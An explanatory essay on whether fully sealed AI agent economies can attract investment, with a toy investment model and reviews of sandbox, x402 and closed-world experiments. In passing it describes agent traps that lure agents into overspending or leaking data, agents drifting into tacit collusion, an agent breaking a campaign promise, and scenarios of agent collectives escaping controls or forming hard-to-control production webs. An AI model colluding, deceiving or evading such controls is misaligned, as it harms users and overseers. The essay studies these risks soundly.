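# Why fully sealed AI agent economies may attract no productive investment

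## What is a sealed AI agent economy, and what could cross its boundary?

An AI agent economy is a set of markets in which AI agents trade with one another. An AI agent is a program that takes a general instruction, forms a plan and carries it out over many steps with little supervision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It also considers agents that shop for people, set prices for sellers and bargain on someone's behalf, often with another agent on the other side. Some researchers want to put a boundary around such markets so that a crash or fraud inside cannot spread to the economy in which people earn and spend. A fully sealed agent economy has a boundary that lets nothing out.

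*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives a small example. Two people want the same holiday flat on the same date. Each has a personal assistant, an AI agent that knows its user's tastes: one user cares about the beach, the other about public transport. Both assistants negotiate with a third agent, which handles the booking. If the first assistant gives way, the second pays it compensation in a virtual currency, which the first can spend later on a request that matters more to its user.

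The deployer is the person or firm that places an agent in the market, pays for its computing power and expects to benefit. In this story, each holidaymaker is a deployer. The operator runs the market and sets the rules of its boundary, such as whether anyone may exchange the virtual currency for euros.

### Origin and permeability

Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked digital markets of this kind a sandbox economy, after the programming term for an isolated space where code can run without damaging anything else. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. People may build a sandbox economy intentionally, for example to run safe experiments, or it may arise spontaneously as more people adopt agents. Permeability is how far events inside the economy can affect the outside, and vice versa. It comes in degrees and varies independently of origin, which gives four combinations.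 Real cases fit three of these combinations reasonably well, but they fit the fourth poorly.

A spontaneous and permeable economy already exists on a modest scale. Developers give agents small budgets to spend through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services automatically in cryptocurrency, typically a coin pegged to the dollar. The crypto exchange Coinbase introduced the protocol, but nobody planned the economy that uses it. The agents buy computing power, live web data and code tools. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites figures from the blockchain analysts Chainalysis showing that one network, Base, had carried over 138 million x402 payments in all by the third quarter of 2026, compared with only about 1,500 by the middle of 2025.

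More than 87% of those payments were for less than ten cents, though. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 11.64 million settlements worth $639,049 in all, or about five and a half cents each. Some of the traffic may not be trade at all. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) points out that people who run the services can generate payments themselves, so blockchain counts can at best put bounds on genuine demand.

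A one-day event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026 is an example of an intentional and permeable economy. Khaleej Times described it in *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026). The organisers gave each agent a digital wallet with dollar-pegged coins. The agents bought coffee and merchandise from real merchants and paid one another for services, and their transactions that day totalled a little over $1,000.

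Research markets come closest to being both intentional and impermeable. *Diagon* (2026) presents a testbed in which every agent can both post tasks and bid to do other agents' tasks. The market records who dealt with whom, removes agents that lose money and copies those that succeed. The researchers can then change one rule and observe the effect on the whole market. They use it to answer questions about market design, not to serve customers. The market is still not completely sealed, because the researchers published their findings.

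The remaining combination, spontaneous and impermeable, has no clear example and probably could not have many, because a tight boundary usually takes deliberate work. Tomašev and colleagues allow that some impermeability might emerge by itself where humans and AI agents find it difficult to transact. Similar partial barriers are appearing in retail. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) notes that Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent from its site, while Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Each company acted independently, and no one designed the overall result.

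In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) deliberately built closed worlds of six agents each but gave the agents no economic strategy to follow. Each agent started with 38 units of "energy", lost three units a day plus a small amount for every call to its language model, and dropped out at zero. It could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but there were only three a day. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, the agents made 86 transfers of energy to one another, including loans, although two of those worlds had no transfers. Trade inside a closed world can therefore start without instructions. In a separate world that offered no productive work, the agents talked and voted but transferred nothing.

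Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agent economies to emerge spontaneously and be permeable by default. Such an economy, if fully permeable, is no different, they say, from AI agents taking part in the human one. They also stress that permeability results from many people's choices and that no single actor controls it, so anyone who wants a tight boundary has to get many parties to agree to it.

### Why anyone would want a seal

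The main fear is contagion. Tomašev and colleagues compare agent economies to high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. The algorithms react to each other's signals, and this feedback can move the market sharply in ways nobody intended before a person has time to step in. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden, severe market collapse that researchers commonly attribute to automated trading. AI agents are far more flexible than those algorithms, and if most people had one, the agents might negotiate with each other at similar speeds over much more than shares. A crash of this kind could do financial harm outside a sufficiently permeable sandbox, but in a sealed one it would destroy only the balances inside.

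The harm from fraud also depends on whether the sandbox is permeable. The same paper describes "agent traps", which are websites or inputs crafted to make an agent overspend or reveal private information. An agent that falls for one loses sandbox money if the sandbox is impermeable, but its user's savings if it is permeable.

A sealed economy could also be a place to test agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators may come to require testing in an impermeable sandbox for agents in higher-risk sectors, but not for those in low-risk ones. This is a narrower proposal than a permanently sealed economy, and it has some experimental support. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that language-model agents converged on the competitive price less well than people do in double auctions, a standard laboratory market in which buyers and sellers both call out prices. Other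 experiments, reviewed in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), found that agents with competing profit goals drifted into tacit collusion and divided the market between them, and that strict enforcement was necessary to curb it.

These findings are reasons to investigate before letting agents trade electricity, for example. They are weaker evidence of what a large agent economy would do, because many of the collusion experiments had only two agents and a fixed script for their interactions.

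*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from much the same group, raises a more speculative worry. It argues that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of many narrower agents that hire each other for the skills they lack. No single developer would have built it, and it might go unnoticed at first. Full insulation would strongly protect against such a collective moving its capabilities outside or manipulating the world beyond the boundary. Tomašev and colleagues nonetheless prefer a boundary with monitored gates, partly because full insulation makes the economy inside less realistic.

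### What can cross the boundary

The 2025 papers define permeability as a single quantity that can be higher or lower. To help identify who would pay to run agents in a sandbox economy, this section divides permeability by what crosses the boundary, since different people want different things to cross. This division elaborates on the framework and appears in neither paper, although Tomašev and colleagues list some of the traffic that a gate would have to check, such as external data coming in, and code, financial transactions and messages going out.

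| Channel | What would cross | Who would gain if it were open |
|---|---|---|
| Money (out) | An agent's earnings, in a form that people can spend | The deployer |
| Goods and finished work (out) | A confirmed booking, a working program, a set of advertising images | The deployer, who can use or sell the work, and outside customers |
| Information (out) | Prices, transaction logs, findings about how agents behave | Researchers and regulators; deployers; rivals who learn from it for free |
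| Trained models (out) | A model that has improved through practice inside | The company that owns the model, which may not be the deployer |
| Reputation (out) | A record of jobs that an agent has done well | The deployer of that agent, and outside buyers who must choose between agents |
| Computing power and energy (in) | Server time and electricity | Deployers, whose agents cannot run without them, and the suppliers who sell them |

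Ordinary commercial use opens several channels at once, for money, information and finished work. *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (The Block, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a marketing agency told an agent to prepare a campaign for a protein bar. The agent made nine payments to two providers, within a budget the agency had approved, and returned social media research and eight campaign images. If the payments had gone out but the research and images could not come back, the agency would have spent its budget on nothing it could show a client. The service is still a pilot, but it gives a fair picture of what deployers expect to get from an agent.

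Information is probably the hardest channel to close. An operator who wants to catch fraud must watch the market, and Tomašev and colleagues call for tamper-proof logs that let human overseers trace a harm back to the decision that caused it. Once an overseer reads such a log and tells a regulator about it, information has left the sandbox. A boundary that let nothing out would prevent most of the supervision that advocates of sandboxes want, so a full seal is best treated as a limiting case.

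Trained models and reputation are easier to overlook because nobody is billed for them. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents' work generates data that can improve their performance, and a firm can copy the improvement to all its other agents. A deployer who could take the improved model out might care little about the money. Reputation can also leave if the operator permits it. Tomašev and colleagues propose digital certificates that a marketplace signs, a seller's agent keeps and a later buyer's agent checks, along with identities that an agent can carry from one platform to another. They propose these to build trust inside the agent economy, but the technique would also let a buyer outside it read the same certificate.

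The last row of the table, unlike the others, shows a flow into the agent economy. Computing power and energy have to come from the human economy even when nothing goes back, and their suppliers want ordinary money for them.

### A full seal and a closed currency

A full seal lets out no money, goods, finished work, information, trained models or reputation. A closed currency is a much smaller restriction. Agents can spend the money inside the sandbox and nobody can exchange it for ordinary money, but other things may still leave. People can easily confuse the two and end up disagreeing about "sealed" economies while talking about different things.

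*Virtual Agent Economies* leaves room for the confusion. It suggests special currencies for AI agents to partly insulate everything else from fast agent trading, and says this could help keep a sandbox "relatively impermeable". On the same page, it says a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless". These statements can both be true, because a special currency restricts only one channel, while a fully impermeable sandbox would have every channel closed. The paper also doesn't insist that an agent currency be closed, and one option it gives is to let people exchange the currency for ordinary money under supervision. Its discussion of community currencies, which some towns and associations issue for local use, mentions both a strict ban on exchange and a looser rule that keeps exchange under a low limit.

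In the holiday flat example, both users benefit if only the currency is closed. One gets the flat. The other's assistant gave way in return for tokens that no bank will accept, but those tokens help to win a real booking later. Both users therefore have a reason to keep paying for their assistants. Under a full seal, the assistants can hold the same negotiation and exchange the same tokens, but neither user gets a place to stay.

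A closed currency can also matter a lot to the agents themselves. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, energy had no use outside, but an agent that ran out had to stop. When the researchers removed this consequence but still displayed balances and allowed transfers, agents made only one transfer across four worlds, compared with 41 in the matched comparison worlds. The currency mattered to agents because of what it could buy inside. This is encouraging for an operator who wants to steer agents with a closed currency, but it leaves open what the deployer gains.

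A closed currency gives less protection than a full seal. It stops a collapse in token prices from directly wiping out anyone's savings, but it does not prevent harm to people who have come to depend on the agents' work. If the market for holiday bookings freezes, travellers go without bookings, whatever the tokens were worth. Tomašev and colleagues similarly say that impermeability depends on how much of all economic activity ends up passing through the sandbox.

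## Why would a firm stay out if no gains can leave?

The case against fully sealed agent economies starts from two passing remarks in *Virtual Agent Economies*. Tomašev and colleagues write that a sandbox economy may never be completely sealed off from the human one, at least not "if it is to have value", and that a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless". The closest they come to giving a reason is that agents will deal with each other and also with people and ordinary businesses, who use ordinary money. This is a good reason to connect an agent market to existing markets if its purpose is to serve them, but it doesn't explain why a firm would refuse to run agents in a market with no such connection.

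*Distributional AGI Safety* comes closer to an explanation. Tomašev and colleagues say in it that the economic value of an agent market is "derived from its ability to affect the real world". This creates a conflict they call the leakage problem, in which any channel that lets the market do something useful could also let a dangerous capability escape. They don't defend the premise about value, but it is hard to dispute if they mean value to people outside the market.

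A softer version of the claim appears in *Summary of a new DeepMind paper* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. It reproduces a summary by Rohan Paul in which a fully closed system "may be safer but less useful". No firm will spend anything on a sealed economy that is useless, but if it is only less useful, some firms will spend something, and the dispute is over how much they will spend.

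*Virtual Agent Economies* also says that impermeable economies are possible and mentions building them for safe experimentation. This is compatible with the idea that fully sealed economies may attract no productive investment, because a research market can be closed to money and goods and still let its findings out. Airlines pay for flight simulators, which carry nobody anywhere, because pilots leave with skills they didn't have before. No airline would buy one if the pilots could never leave or forgot everything on the way out. On this reading, a sandbox is useless to people outside if nothing can leave it, but findings alone can be enough to make it useful to researchers.

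### The argument in steps

The remarks suggest an argument about investment, which runs as follows.

1. A firm makes a productive investment only if it expects to gain more than it would by using the same resources elsewhere.
2. Running capable agents takes computing power and energy, and somebody has to buy these in the human economy with ordinary money.
3. A deployer gains from what its agents do inside only if something of value crosses the boundary outwards.
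4. Under a full seal, nothing crosses the boundary outwards.
5. Therefore, under a full seal, a deployer bears a cost and gains nothing, so no firm makes a productive investment.

Most of these premises are uncontroversial. The first has exceptions, since firms sometimes invest out of vanity or by mistake, but such investments are a poor basis for an economy. The second is a fact about data centres, and the fourth is the definition of a full seal.

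The argument depends most on its third premise, that deployers live outside the boundary and that anything they get from the sandbox has to reach them there. Online games fit this premise, even though players spend real money on items they can never take out of the game, because the enjoyment of seeing those items and showing them to friends reaches players in the outside world. Under a full seal, they could not even look at the screen. The premise clearly fails only for a deployer who cares about what happens inside for its own sake, without ever learning how it went. Such a person could exist, but probably would not be making investment decisions at a large company.

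A deployer could also receive money from outside the sandbox, such as a government grant for taking part. The grant would give the firm a reason to run agents, but the money would pass from one outside party to another, and someone would still have to want the result enough to pay for it.

Real boundaries always let something out, so the third premise must be paired with a weaker one: the benefits that can still leave are too small to pay for agents at scale. This weaker premise is much easier to doubt. A firm might learn enough from a closed market to justify spending a lot on agents, or it might learn everything useful in a week.

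### Imports without exports

The second premise deserves a closer look, because trade inside a sandbox can give the impression that the agents are paying their own way. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a cryptocurrency that takes the cost of computing as its anchor, has a simple equation for the finances of a single agent:

next balance = current balance + revenue − operating cost

An agent pays for every call to its language model and for many of its tools. *ClawCoin* notes that an agent without a funded budget cannot reason or act and is effectively offline. An agent can avoid this by selling services to other agents, and if it sells enough, its balance grows.

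That works for one agent, but it can't work for all of them together. When one agent pays another, the first balance falls by as much as the second rises. Add up the balances of everyone inside and these payments cancel, which leaves:

change in total balances = sales to the outside − purchases from the outside

If nothing can leave, the agent economy sells nothing to the outside but still has to buy electricity and server time from it. Its total outside sales minus purchases therefore falls for as long as the agents keep running.

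Suppose 100 agents start with $1,000 each and each uses $10 of outside computing power a day. Together they have $100,000 and spend $1,000 a day, so the money runs out after 100 days. Trading with each other can change which agent goes offline first and help them do more with each dollar, but it can't bring in more money.

In Zhang and Shang's closed worlds, transfers of "energy" between agents created no new energy. New energy came only from the researchers' puzzles, so the researchers were, in effect, the outside customer. Someone outside also had to provide the computing power to run the language models, and in-world energy could not pay for it.

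With a closed currency, the deficit appears in the deployers' bank accounts instead of the agents' balances. No power company accepts sandbox tokens, so the agents can't pay the outside bill even on the first day. Their balances may still look healthy, and may even grow if the operator issues more tokens. Moving the data centre inside the boundary doesn't remove the deficit either, because its chips still need power and eventually wear out, and their replacements come from a factory outside.

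Computing tends to get cheaper, which would make the agents' money last longer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If the 100 agents' daily bill fell by 1% every day forever, their $100,000 would never quite run out. No cost has ever fallen that fast for long, and even if one did, the people who put up the $100,000 would get none of it back.

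Running a large AI operation takes a lot of outside money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A sandbox economy could be far smaller and still need a patient sponsor to cover its costs.

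The accounting shows that somebody outside has to cover the gap for as long as the sandbox runs, even if agents reinvest their own balances. It doesn't prove that nobody would pay. Public libraries run a permanent deficit in the same sense, and towns cover it because residents value the books. But a full seal rules out the motive of start-up investors, who cover deficits for years because they expect sales later.

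### What the chips could earn elsewhere

The cost is also higher than the bill, because a firm that commits chips to a sandbox gives up whatever they would have earned in their next best use. Economists call this the opportunity cost, and in 2026 it was often high.

An H100 is an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the rent in mid-October was $2.74 per chip per hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, a firm that owned 1,000 of these chips and ran them in a sealed sandbox for a year would give up about $24 million in rent.

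The rent for the newer H200 chip had also climbed 160% since January, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, based on data from Ornn and cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, although ageing chips normally lose value. An owner therefore could not assume that its older machines were worthless elsewhere and that it would lose nothing by putting them in the sandbox.

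AI companies with their own customers may give up more than rent. Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool for research, training and serving customers, and it says customers want more than it can supply. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This is an average over everything the company does, and it leaves out staff and other costs, so it doesn't measure what one more dollar of computing would bring in. But for a company that can't meet demand, the forgone profit is unlikely to be trivial.

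A shortage of computing power has already helped end a product that did have an outside market. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that OpenAI dropped its video app Sora partly to free computing power for coding and business products. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "very tough trades" over things it wasn't pursuing for lack of computing power. The public could use Sora's videos anywhere, so a sandbox whose products can't leave would have a weaker case when competing for the same chips.

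Not every firm is short of chips, though. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who suggest that some start-ups had committed to more servers than they needed, and these start-ups were apparently looking for tenants. Idle servers make a sandbox cheaper to run, but a firm that could rent them out still gives up that income by using them itself. If a glut pushed rents close to the price of the electricity, this opportunity cost would nearly disappear, leaving only the direct costs.

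### A small model

A simple model can show how these pieces fit together. Its numbers are fictional and are meant only to show which quantities matter.

A firm chooses an amount c, in millions of dollars, to spend on computing power for its agents in a sandbox. The firm can gain in two ways.

The firm gains knowledge, such as how its agents behave in a crowded market. The value of this knowledge, also in millions, is R(c) = 3(1 − e^(−2.2c)). It rises steeply at first and then flattens out just below $3 million. The first $100,000 of spending brings knowledge worth about $590,000. After the firm has spent $1 million, the next $100,000 brings only about $66,000, because the agents mostly repeat what the firm has already seen.

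The agents also produce output, such as software or designs, which would be worth 1.6c outside. The firm can use or sell a fraction λ of it there, the export share, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The exit stays open long enough for the firm to get this output through with probability q, so the firm receives 1.6qλc from exports on average.

Each dollar of spending costs the firm $1.20: the dollar itself and 20 cents of profit forgone elsewhere. The firm therefore chooses c to maximise

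R(c) + 1.6qλc − 1.2c

It should keep spending until the last dollar brings in exactly $1.20. The last dollar brings in learning worth 6.6e^(−2.2c), which is the slope of the learning curve, plus exports worth 1.6qλ. Setting the sum equal to 1.2 and solving for c gives

c = ln(6.6 / (1.2 − 1.6qλ)) / 2.2

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula holds as long as 1.6qλ is less than 1.2.

If the firm can export nothing, λ is 0 and it spends about $0.77 million on computing. The project is small but well worth doing, because it yields learning worth $2.45 million at a cost of $0.93 million. If half the output can leave and the exit is certain to stay open, the firm spends about $1.3 million. Each dollar of computing brings in only 80 cents of exports, which doesn't cover its cost. But the exports reduce the net cost of learning from $1.20 to 40 cents per dollar spent, so the firm goes on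 learning for longer.

Under the same conditions, a $10 million project would give the firm learning worth almost $3 million and exports worth $8 million, but it would cost $12 million. The firm would lose $1 million, even though it would learn more than from the smaller project.

Once the firm has learned nearly everything, only exports can justify further spending. Each extra dollar then has to bring in at least $1.20 of exports, so expansion pays only if

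λ > 1.2 / (1.6q)

If exit is certain, the threshold export share is 0.75. Above that, every further dollar spent earns a profit, and the model sets no limit on spending. A real firm would eventually reach a limit, because its output would become harder to sell or it would run out of chips.

| Export share λ | Spending if the exit is certain (q = 1) | Spending if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.77m | $0.77m |
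| 0.25 | $0.96m | $0.92m |
| 0.5 | $1.27m | $1.12m |
| 0.7 | $2.01m | $1.40m |
| 0.75 | No limit | $1.51m |
| 0.9 | No limit | $2.24m |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Spending grows slowly over most of this range and then jumps. Raising the export share from 0 to 0.5 would lead the firm to add about half a million dollars, while going from 0.7 to 0.8 would add far more. An operator who tried only shares up to 0.5 might conclude that firms aren't very interested.

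The threshold is the return on a dollar elsewhere ($1.20) divided by the return on a dollar inside the sandbox ($1.60), adjusted for doubt about the exit. The model therefore assumes that agents are a third more productive in the sandbox than in their best alternative use. If they were equally productive in both places, the threshold would be 1 even if the exit were certain. The firm would have no reason to expand in the sandbox if any of its output had to stay there, because it could do the same work outside and keep everything.

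So to attract large deployers, a sandbox economy has to offer something they can't get elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people may come to use sandbox economies mainly for their infrastructure, which would let certified agents coordinate easily and make their transactions simple to verify. They also expect agents to specialise if the market rewards each one for its contribution to a finished job. It is unknown whether these advantages would raise productivity by a third or by 3%.

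### Doubt about the exit

A firm usually has to commit resources before it knows whether it can get the results out. The probability q represents this uncertainty, and fairly modest doubts have a large effect.

If the firm thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the exit will close, q is 0.8 and the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.94. The operator would then have to let out nearly all the output to attract investment at scale. If q falls below 0.75, the threshold exceeds 1, and even a promise to let out all the output would not be enough.

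A firm that spends $10 million where the export share is 0.8 makes $3.8 million if the exit stays open. If the exit closes, the firm keeps its learning but loses $9 million. With q at 0.8, its expected gain is $1.24 million. The firm would choose a smaller project instead, because spending only $1.65 million gives an expected gain of about $2.6 million. A cautious firm would have even more reason to choose the smaller project, to avoid risking a $9 million loss.

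A firm could reasonably doubt that its gains would be able to leave, because the proposals for safe sandboxes include several ways to stop them. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers, which are automatic rules that slow or halt trading when it becomes too volatile. The strongest version pauses all non-essential agent activity until someone has identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. They would also let the market freeze the assets of an agent that breaches trust and revoke its identity credentials. *Virtual Agent Economies* adds temporary holds on accounts or transactions while an automated system gathers evidence. If another firm's agent triggers a halt, a deployer that has done nothing wrong could be unable to withdraw its output.

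An operator can't fully remove a firm's doubt by promising that gains will be able to leave. Permeability depends on many parties, as Tomašev and colleagues stress, so banks, regulators and outside marketplaces could each block some transfers even if the operator wanted to allow them.

How much a closure costs a firm depends on how easily the firm can change its plans. Anthropic's revenue in 2026 depended on capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tom's Hardware lists several supply contracts that Anthropic can leave only in narrow circumstances. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. A firm with such contracts couldn't cancel its computing bill when a sandbox closed, but it could move the chips to other work, which it would find quickly in a shortage. It would be left with half-finished jobs, balances in a closed currency, and any deposit that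 the market required from its agents, none of which it could use elsewhere.

The model crudely treats a closure as total and permanent, whereas a circuit breaker might halt trading for an afternoon. For a firm that cares only about averages, q is better read as the fraction of its expected export income that remains after all interruptions. A market that paused often but briefly might then have a q of 0.98.

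The model also assumes that the firm keeps what it has learned when the exit closes, as it would if its staff watched the agents throughout. If the firm had to take its findings out through the same exit, a q of 0.8 would cut its spending with no exports from $0.77 million to $0.67 million.

Because λ and q enter the formula only as a product, an operator can make up for a lower export share with a more dependable exit. The firm spends $1.61 million with an export share of 0.9 and a q of 0.7, but $1.76 million with a share of 0.7 and a q of 0.95. An operator might therefore attract more investment by publishing in advance exactly what triggers a halt and how long a halt can last than by offering a generous export rule that firms don't trust.

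### What changes with the numbers

The numbers are fictional, so the next table shows which results depend on them. It changes one assumption at a time, except in the third row, where the learning curve becomes both higher and slower.

| Assumption | Spending with no exports (λ = 0) | Export share needed for expansion (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $0.77m | 0.75 |
| Learning worth up to $30m instead of $3m | $1.82m | 0.75 |
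| Learning worth up to $30m, but ten times slower to run out | $7.75m | 0.75 |
| No profit forgone elsewhere | $0.86m | 0.63 |
| Profit forgone of $1.08 per dollar instead of $0.20 | $0.52m | 1.30 (impossible) |
| Output worth $2.40 per dollar instead of $1.60 | $0.77m | 0.50 |

The learning curve doesn't affect the threshold, which applies after learning has run out, but it has a large effect on how much the firm spends before then. That spending depends more on how long the firm keeps learning from a sandbox than on how valuable the first lessons are. Making the learning ten times as valuable raises spending only from $0.77 million to $1.82 million, because the firm still learns nearly everything early on. Making the learning run out more slowly as well raises spending tenfold.

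The model assumes that the firm eventually runs out of things to learn. If each further dollar always yielded lessons worth more than $1.20, the firm would keep expanding without exporting any output. This is a serious possibility in markets where the other agents keep improving, since old lessons may stop applying. Estimating the size of these returns requires evidence about how AI companies train and test their models.

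The row with $1.08 of forgone profit uses Anthropic's average revenue of $2.08 per dollar of computing to estimate the return elsewhere. It gives a threshold above 1, so a firm in this position wouldn't expand in the sandbox at any export share. That threshold may be too high, because a company that earns $2.08 outside might also produce more than $1.60 inside. A more reliable conclusion is that firms with the most capable agents also tend to have the best alternatives, so an operator that wants them may have to offer more than it would to a start-up with idle servers.

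### Full and partial seals

In the model, setting λ to 0 blocks the output but still lets the learning out, so it describes a partial seal. A full seal blocks the learning too. The firm then gains nothing and pays $1.20 for every dollar it spends, so its best choice is to spend nothing. This result holds whatever numbers are used, as long as computing power costs something.

If an agent economy is fully sealed, the claim that firms won't invest in it is true almost by definition. The rare exceptions are a deployer that cares about an economy it will never hear from and a firm that someone else pays to take part. But the claim is less informative than it sounds, because a sandbox that an operator supervises already lets some information out and so isn't fully sealed.

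Under a partial seal, the claim is about how much a firm would invest, and it could turn out to be false. Even with no exports, the firm in the model was right to make a small investment. Whether a real firm would go beyond a trial depends on how quickly its learning runs out and how its returns inside compare with those elsewhere, which are empirical questions. AI companies do spend heavily on work that brings in no immediate revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, though the company could take the results of that work wherever it liked.

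## Could the agents keep the economy growing by themselves?

The case against full seals depends on investors being outside the boundary, but agents inside might invest instead. An agent could write software for others, save what it earns and spend the savings on hiring more agents. If enough agents did this, the economy could grow for years without paying any outside owner, and it would hardly matter that deployers gain nothing.

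The objection is serious, because sealing an economy does not in itself prevent the agents inside from working and trading. But even if the economy can keep itself going, people outside may still have no reason to start it or add to it.

### Machines that consume

Economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as objects. Money spent on a machine counts as an investment, which pays off only through what the machine later makes. In the conference slides *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) instead describes both as "entities" that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply labour or other services in return. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a Darden School of Business article on the same work, quotes him: "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". A machine doesn't need to be conscious to fit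 this description, and one of Korinek's examples is a computer virus.

The accounting in his model is short:

resources absorbed by humans + resources absorbed by machines = total output

Output depends on human labour, machine labour and a fixed resource such as land or energy. Machines absorb all of this output if humans absorb none, and Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible".

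A made-up example shows how such an economy could grow. Suppose that it takes one unit of output to keep a machine running for a year or to build a new one, and that N machines with T units of electricity produce 2√(NT) units a year. The machines spend all their output on themselves, so

next year's machines = 2√(NT)

An economy that starts with 100 machines and 100 units of electricity has 200 machines after one year, 283 after two and 336 after three. The number levels off at 400, four times the starting number, because upkeep then takes all the output. The economy sends nothing outside during this growth.

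The example also shows that the agents need outsiders to provide the first 100 machines and to supply the electricity. Here the number of machines always settles at four times the electricity supply, T, so reaching 500 would take another 25 units of electricity. Whoever supplies those units gets nothing for them. Better technology could also raise the ceiling, and the agents might invent it themselves.

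Korinek lists ways machines could come to command resources within a system of property rights. They could start with an endowment, or accumulate more because they are more productive or more patient than people. Machines can't accumulate anything before they exist, so the endowment has to come first, and Korinek doesn't explain in his slides why anyone would provide it.

### A loop with no customer

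In the blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he labels speculative, Scott Alexander imagines a maker of electric-car batteries that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines. Later an automated fund owns the company, and its only customers are trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If every firm became like this, there would be mines, factories and rising output, but no person would use any of it.

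His simplest version has two companies. One buys steel and sells mining robots, while the other buys mining robots and sells steel. They could expand indefinitely even if nobody else wanted either product.

Alexander then argues against his own scenario. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones can sell to companies that sell to people, so each chain of customers should end with a person. He says a rich enough person could pay for a closed loop but has no reason to want one. He also thinks humans will always be the stockholders of last resort, although he adds "is this right?" The remaining possibility is that a closed loop forms by accident. As an example of an unintended outcome, he mentions two pricing algorithms that pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

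Accidents of this kind are easier to imagine in an open economy than in a sealed one. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes automated companies in materials, construction and utilities that gradually form a "production web" that needs no input from companies outside it. These companies grew out of ordinary firms, so they already have buildings, machines and customers when they stop needing outside companies. They go on selling cheap goods to people while the web becomes harder to control. Agents in a sandbox that an operator seals on its first day have no such history. Critch's story is therefore a reason to worry that a permeable economy might close itself off later, but it doesn't suggest that an economy sealed from the start would attract investors.

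Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that "Consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production", in a passage that Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Adam Smith* reproduces. This is a good reason to call a self-feeding economy with no consumers pointless, but not to expect it to stop, because Smith was saying what production is for. He goes on to complain that the mercantile system, the trade policy he was attacking, treated production as the goal and constantly sacrificed consumers to it. So he knew that an economy could run in the way he condemned.

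McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, gives Smith's idea a mathematical form. He considers an economy in which no human takes part in production and the aim is to maximise what people consume, weighted by the prices they pay. A good that no human buys directly, such as an engine that goes straight into a car, gets a price of zero, but it can have a "shadow price" that reflects how much it helps to make things people do buy. Building on work by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, McAllester shows that a production plan is optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it, exactly when there is a set of shadow prices at which every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

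McAllester doesn't discuss sealed economies, but the result extends easily to them. If no good reaches a human buyer, every price is zero. Shadow prices of zero then satisfy the condition for any feasible plan, including one where the agents produce nothing. The agents could still quote each other prices in a closed currency, but by this measure their activity would add no value.

Someone could reply that agents are consumers too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) mentions a "successor view", on which a shift of consumption from humans to agents could count as improving welfare. On that view, a sealed economy might satisfy Smith's maxim, but it would still need a sponsor who held the view strongly enough to pay for the servers.

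### What agents did with their earnings

Two experiments from 2026 offer evidence on whether agents would keep such an economy going. Zhang and Shang ran 24 small worlds with productive work for 25 days each, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models. Each day, agents could solve three security puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units of energy, and an automatic checker awarded the energy for correct solutions. The researchers also supplied the starting energy, the record of balances, and tools for sending messages, voting and making transfers.

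This base supported a fair amount of economic activity. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, agents made 18 loans. Agents that couldn't afford the next daily charge received transfers on 34 occasions, and in 30 of those cases the agent was still running after the charge. In half of those worlds an elected agent handed out the puzzles, and some candidates offered work in exchange for votes. One candidate promised a supporter one of the three puzzles, won the election, gave all three to others and later admitted breaking its promise.

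However, the agents in those 12 worlds earned only 944 units of energy, while daily charges and model calls used about 3,840. Work therefore covered about a quarter of their energy use, and their starting energy covered nearly all the rest. At the average rate of use, an agent's starting 38 units would last about eight days, and the agents lasted 11 days on average.

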